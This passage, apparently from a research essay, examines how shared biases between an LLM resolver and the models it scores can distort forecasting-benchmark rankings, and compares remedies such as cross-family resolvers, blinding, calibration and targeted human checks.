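Using a resolver from a different family is the most obvious way to reduce shared errors. Li and colleagues' scores fell sharply as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. But Goel and colleagues found that judges favour similar models from other families too, so family is only a rough guide to which models share errors. Benchmark designers could instead test several candidate resolvers on questions that people have already resolved, and choose one whose mistakes overlap little with any forecaster's.

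A less accurate resolver can still be the better choice for ranking forecasters if its errors don't favour one of them. Suppose a resolver makes random errors on 4% of questions. If two forecasters are equally cautious, the expected gap between their scores is multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.92, so a lead of 0.015 becomes about 0.014. Suppose a second resolver is wrong on only 2% of questions, but always in the same forecaster's favour. If the two forecasts are 0.3 apart, these errors shift the gap by 0.012. The more accurate resolver is still better for traders who want correct payouts.

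Hiding the forecasts and the forecasters' identities from the resolver takes almost no effort, and Chae and colleagues' results suggest that it removes the effect of knowing who gave each answer. It also prevents the resolver from simply agreeing with a forecast. UMA's experimental bot lacks this protection because it checks its answers against the market price. Hiding forecasts does not correct beliefs or interpretations that the resolver and a forecaster already share.

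Instructing the model to avoid bias and rewording the answers are less reliable. Li and colleagues compared ways to stop GPT-4 from wrongly favouring models that had learned from it, measuring how much more often it erred in their favour than against them. The figure was 17.8 with no remedy, 18.3 with a prompt meant to reduce the bias and 18.7 with paraphrased answers. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

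Human checks can catch shared errors directly. A wrong resolution changes the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores on a question by twice the gap between their forecasts, so checks are most useful on the questions where the forecasters disagreed most. If 200 of the 1,499 questions had gaps above 0.3, one person could check them in about 43 hours, compared with 325 hours for the whole set. If the forecasts on the remaining questions were 0.1 apart on average and 2% of those resolutions were wrong, the errors would shift the average score difference by less than 0.004, about a quarter of Gemini's lead, even if they all favoured Gemini.
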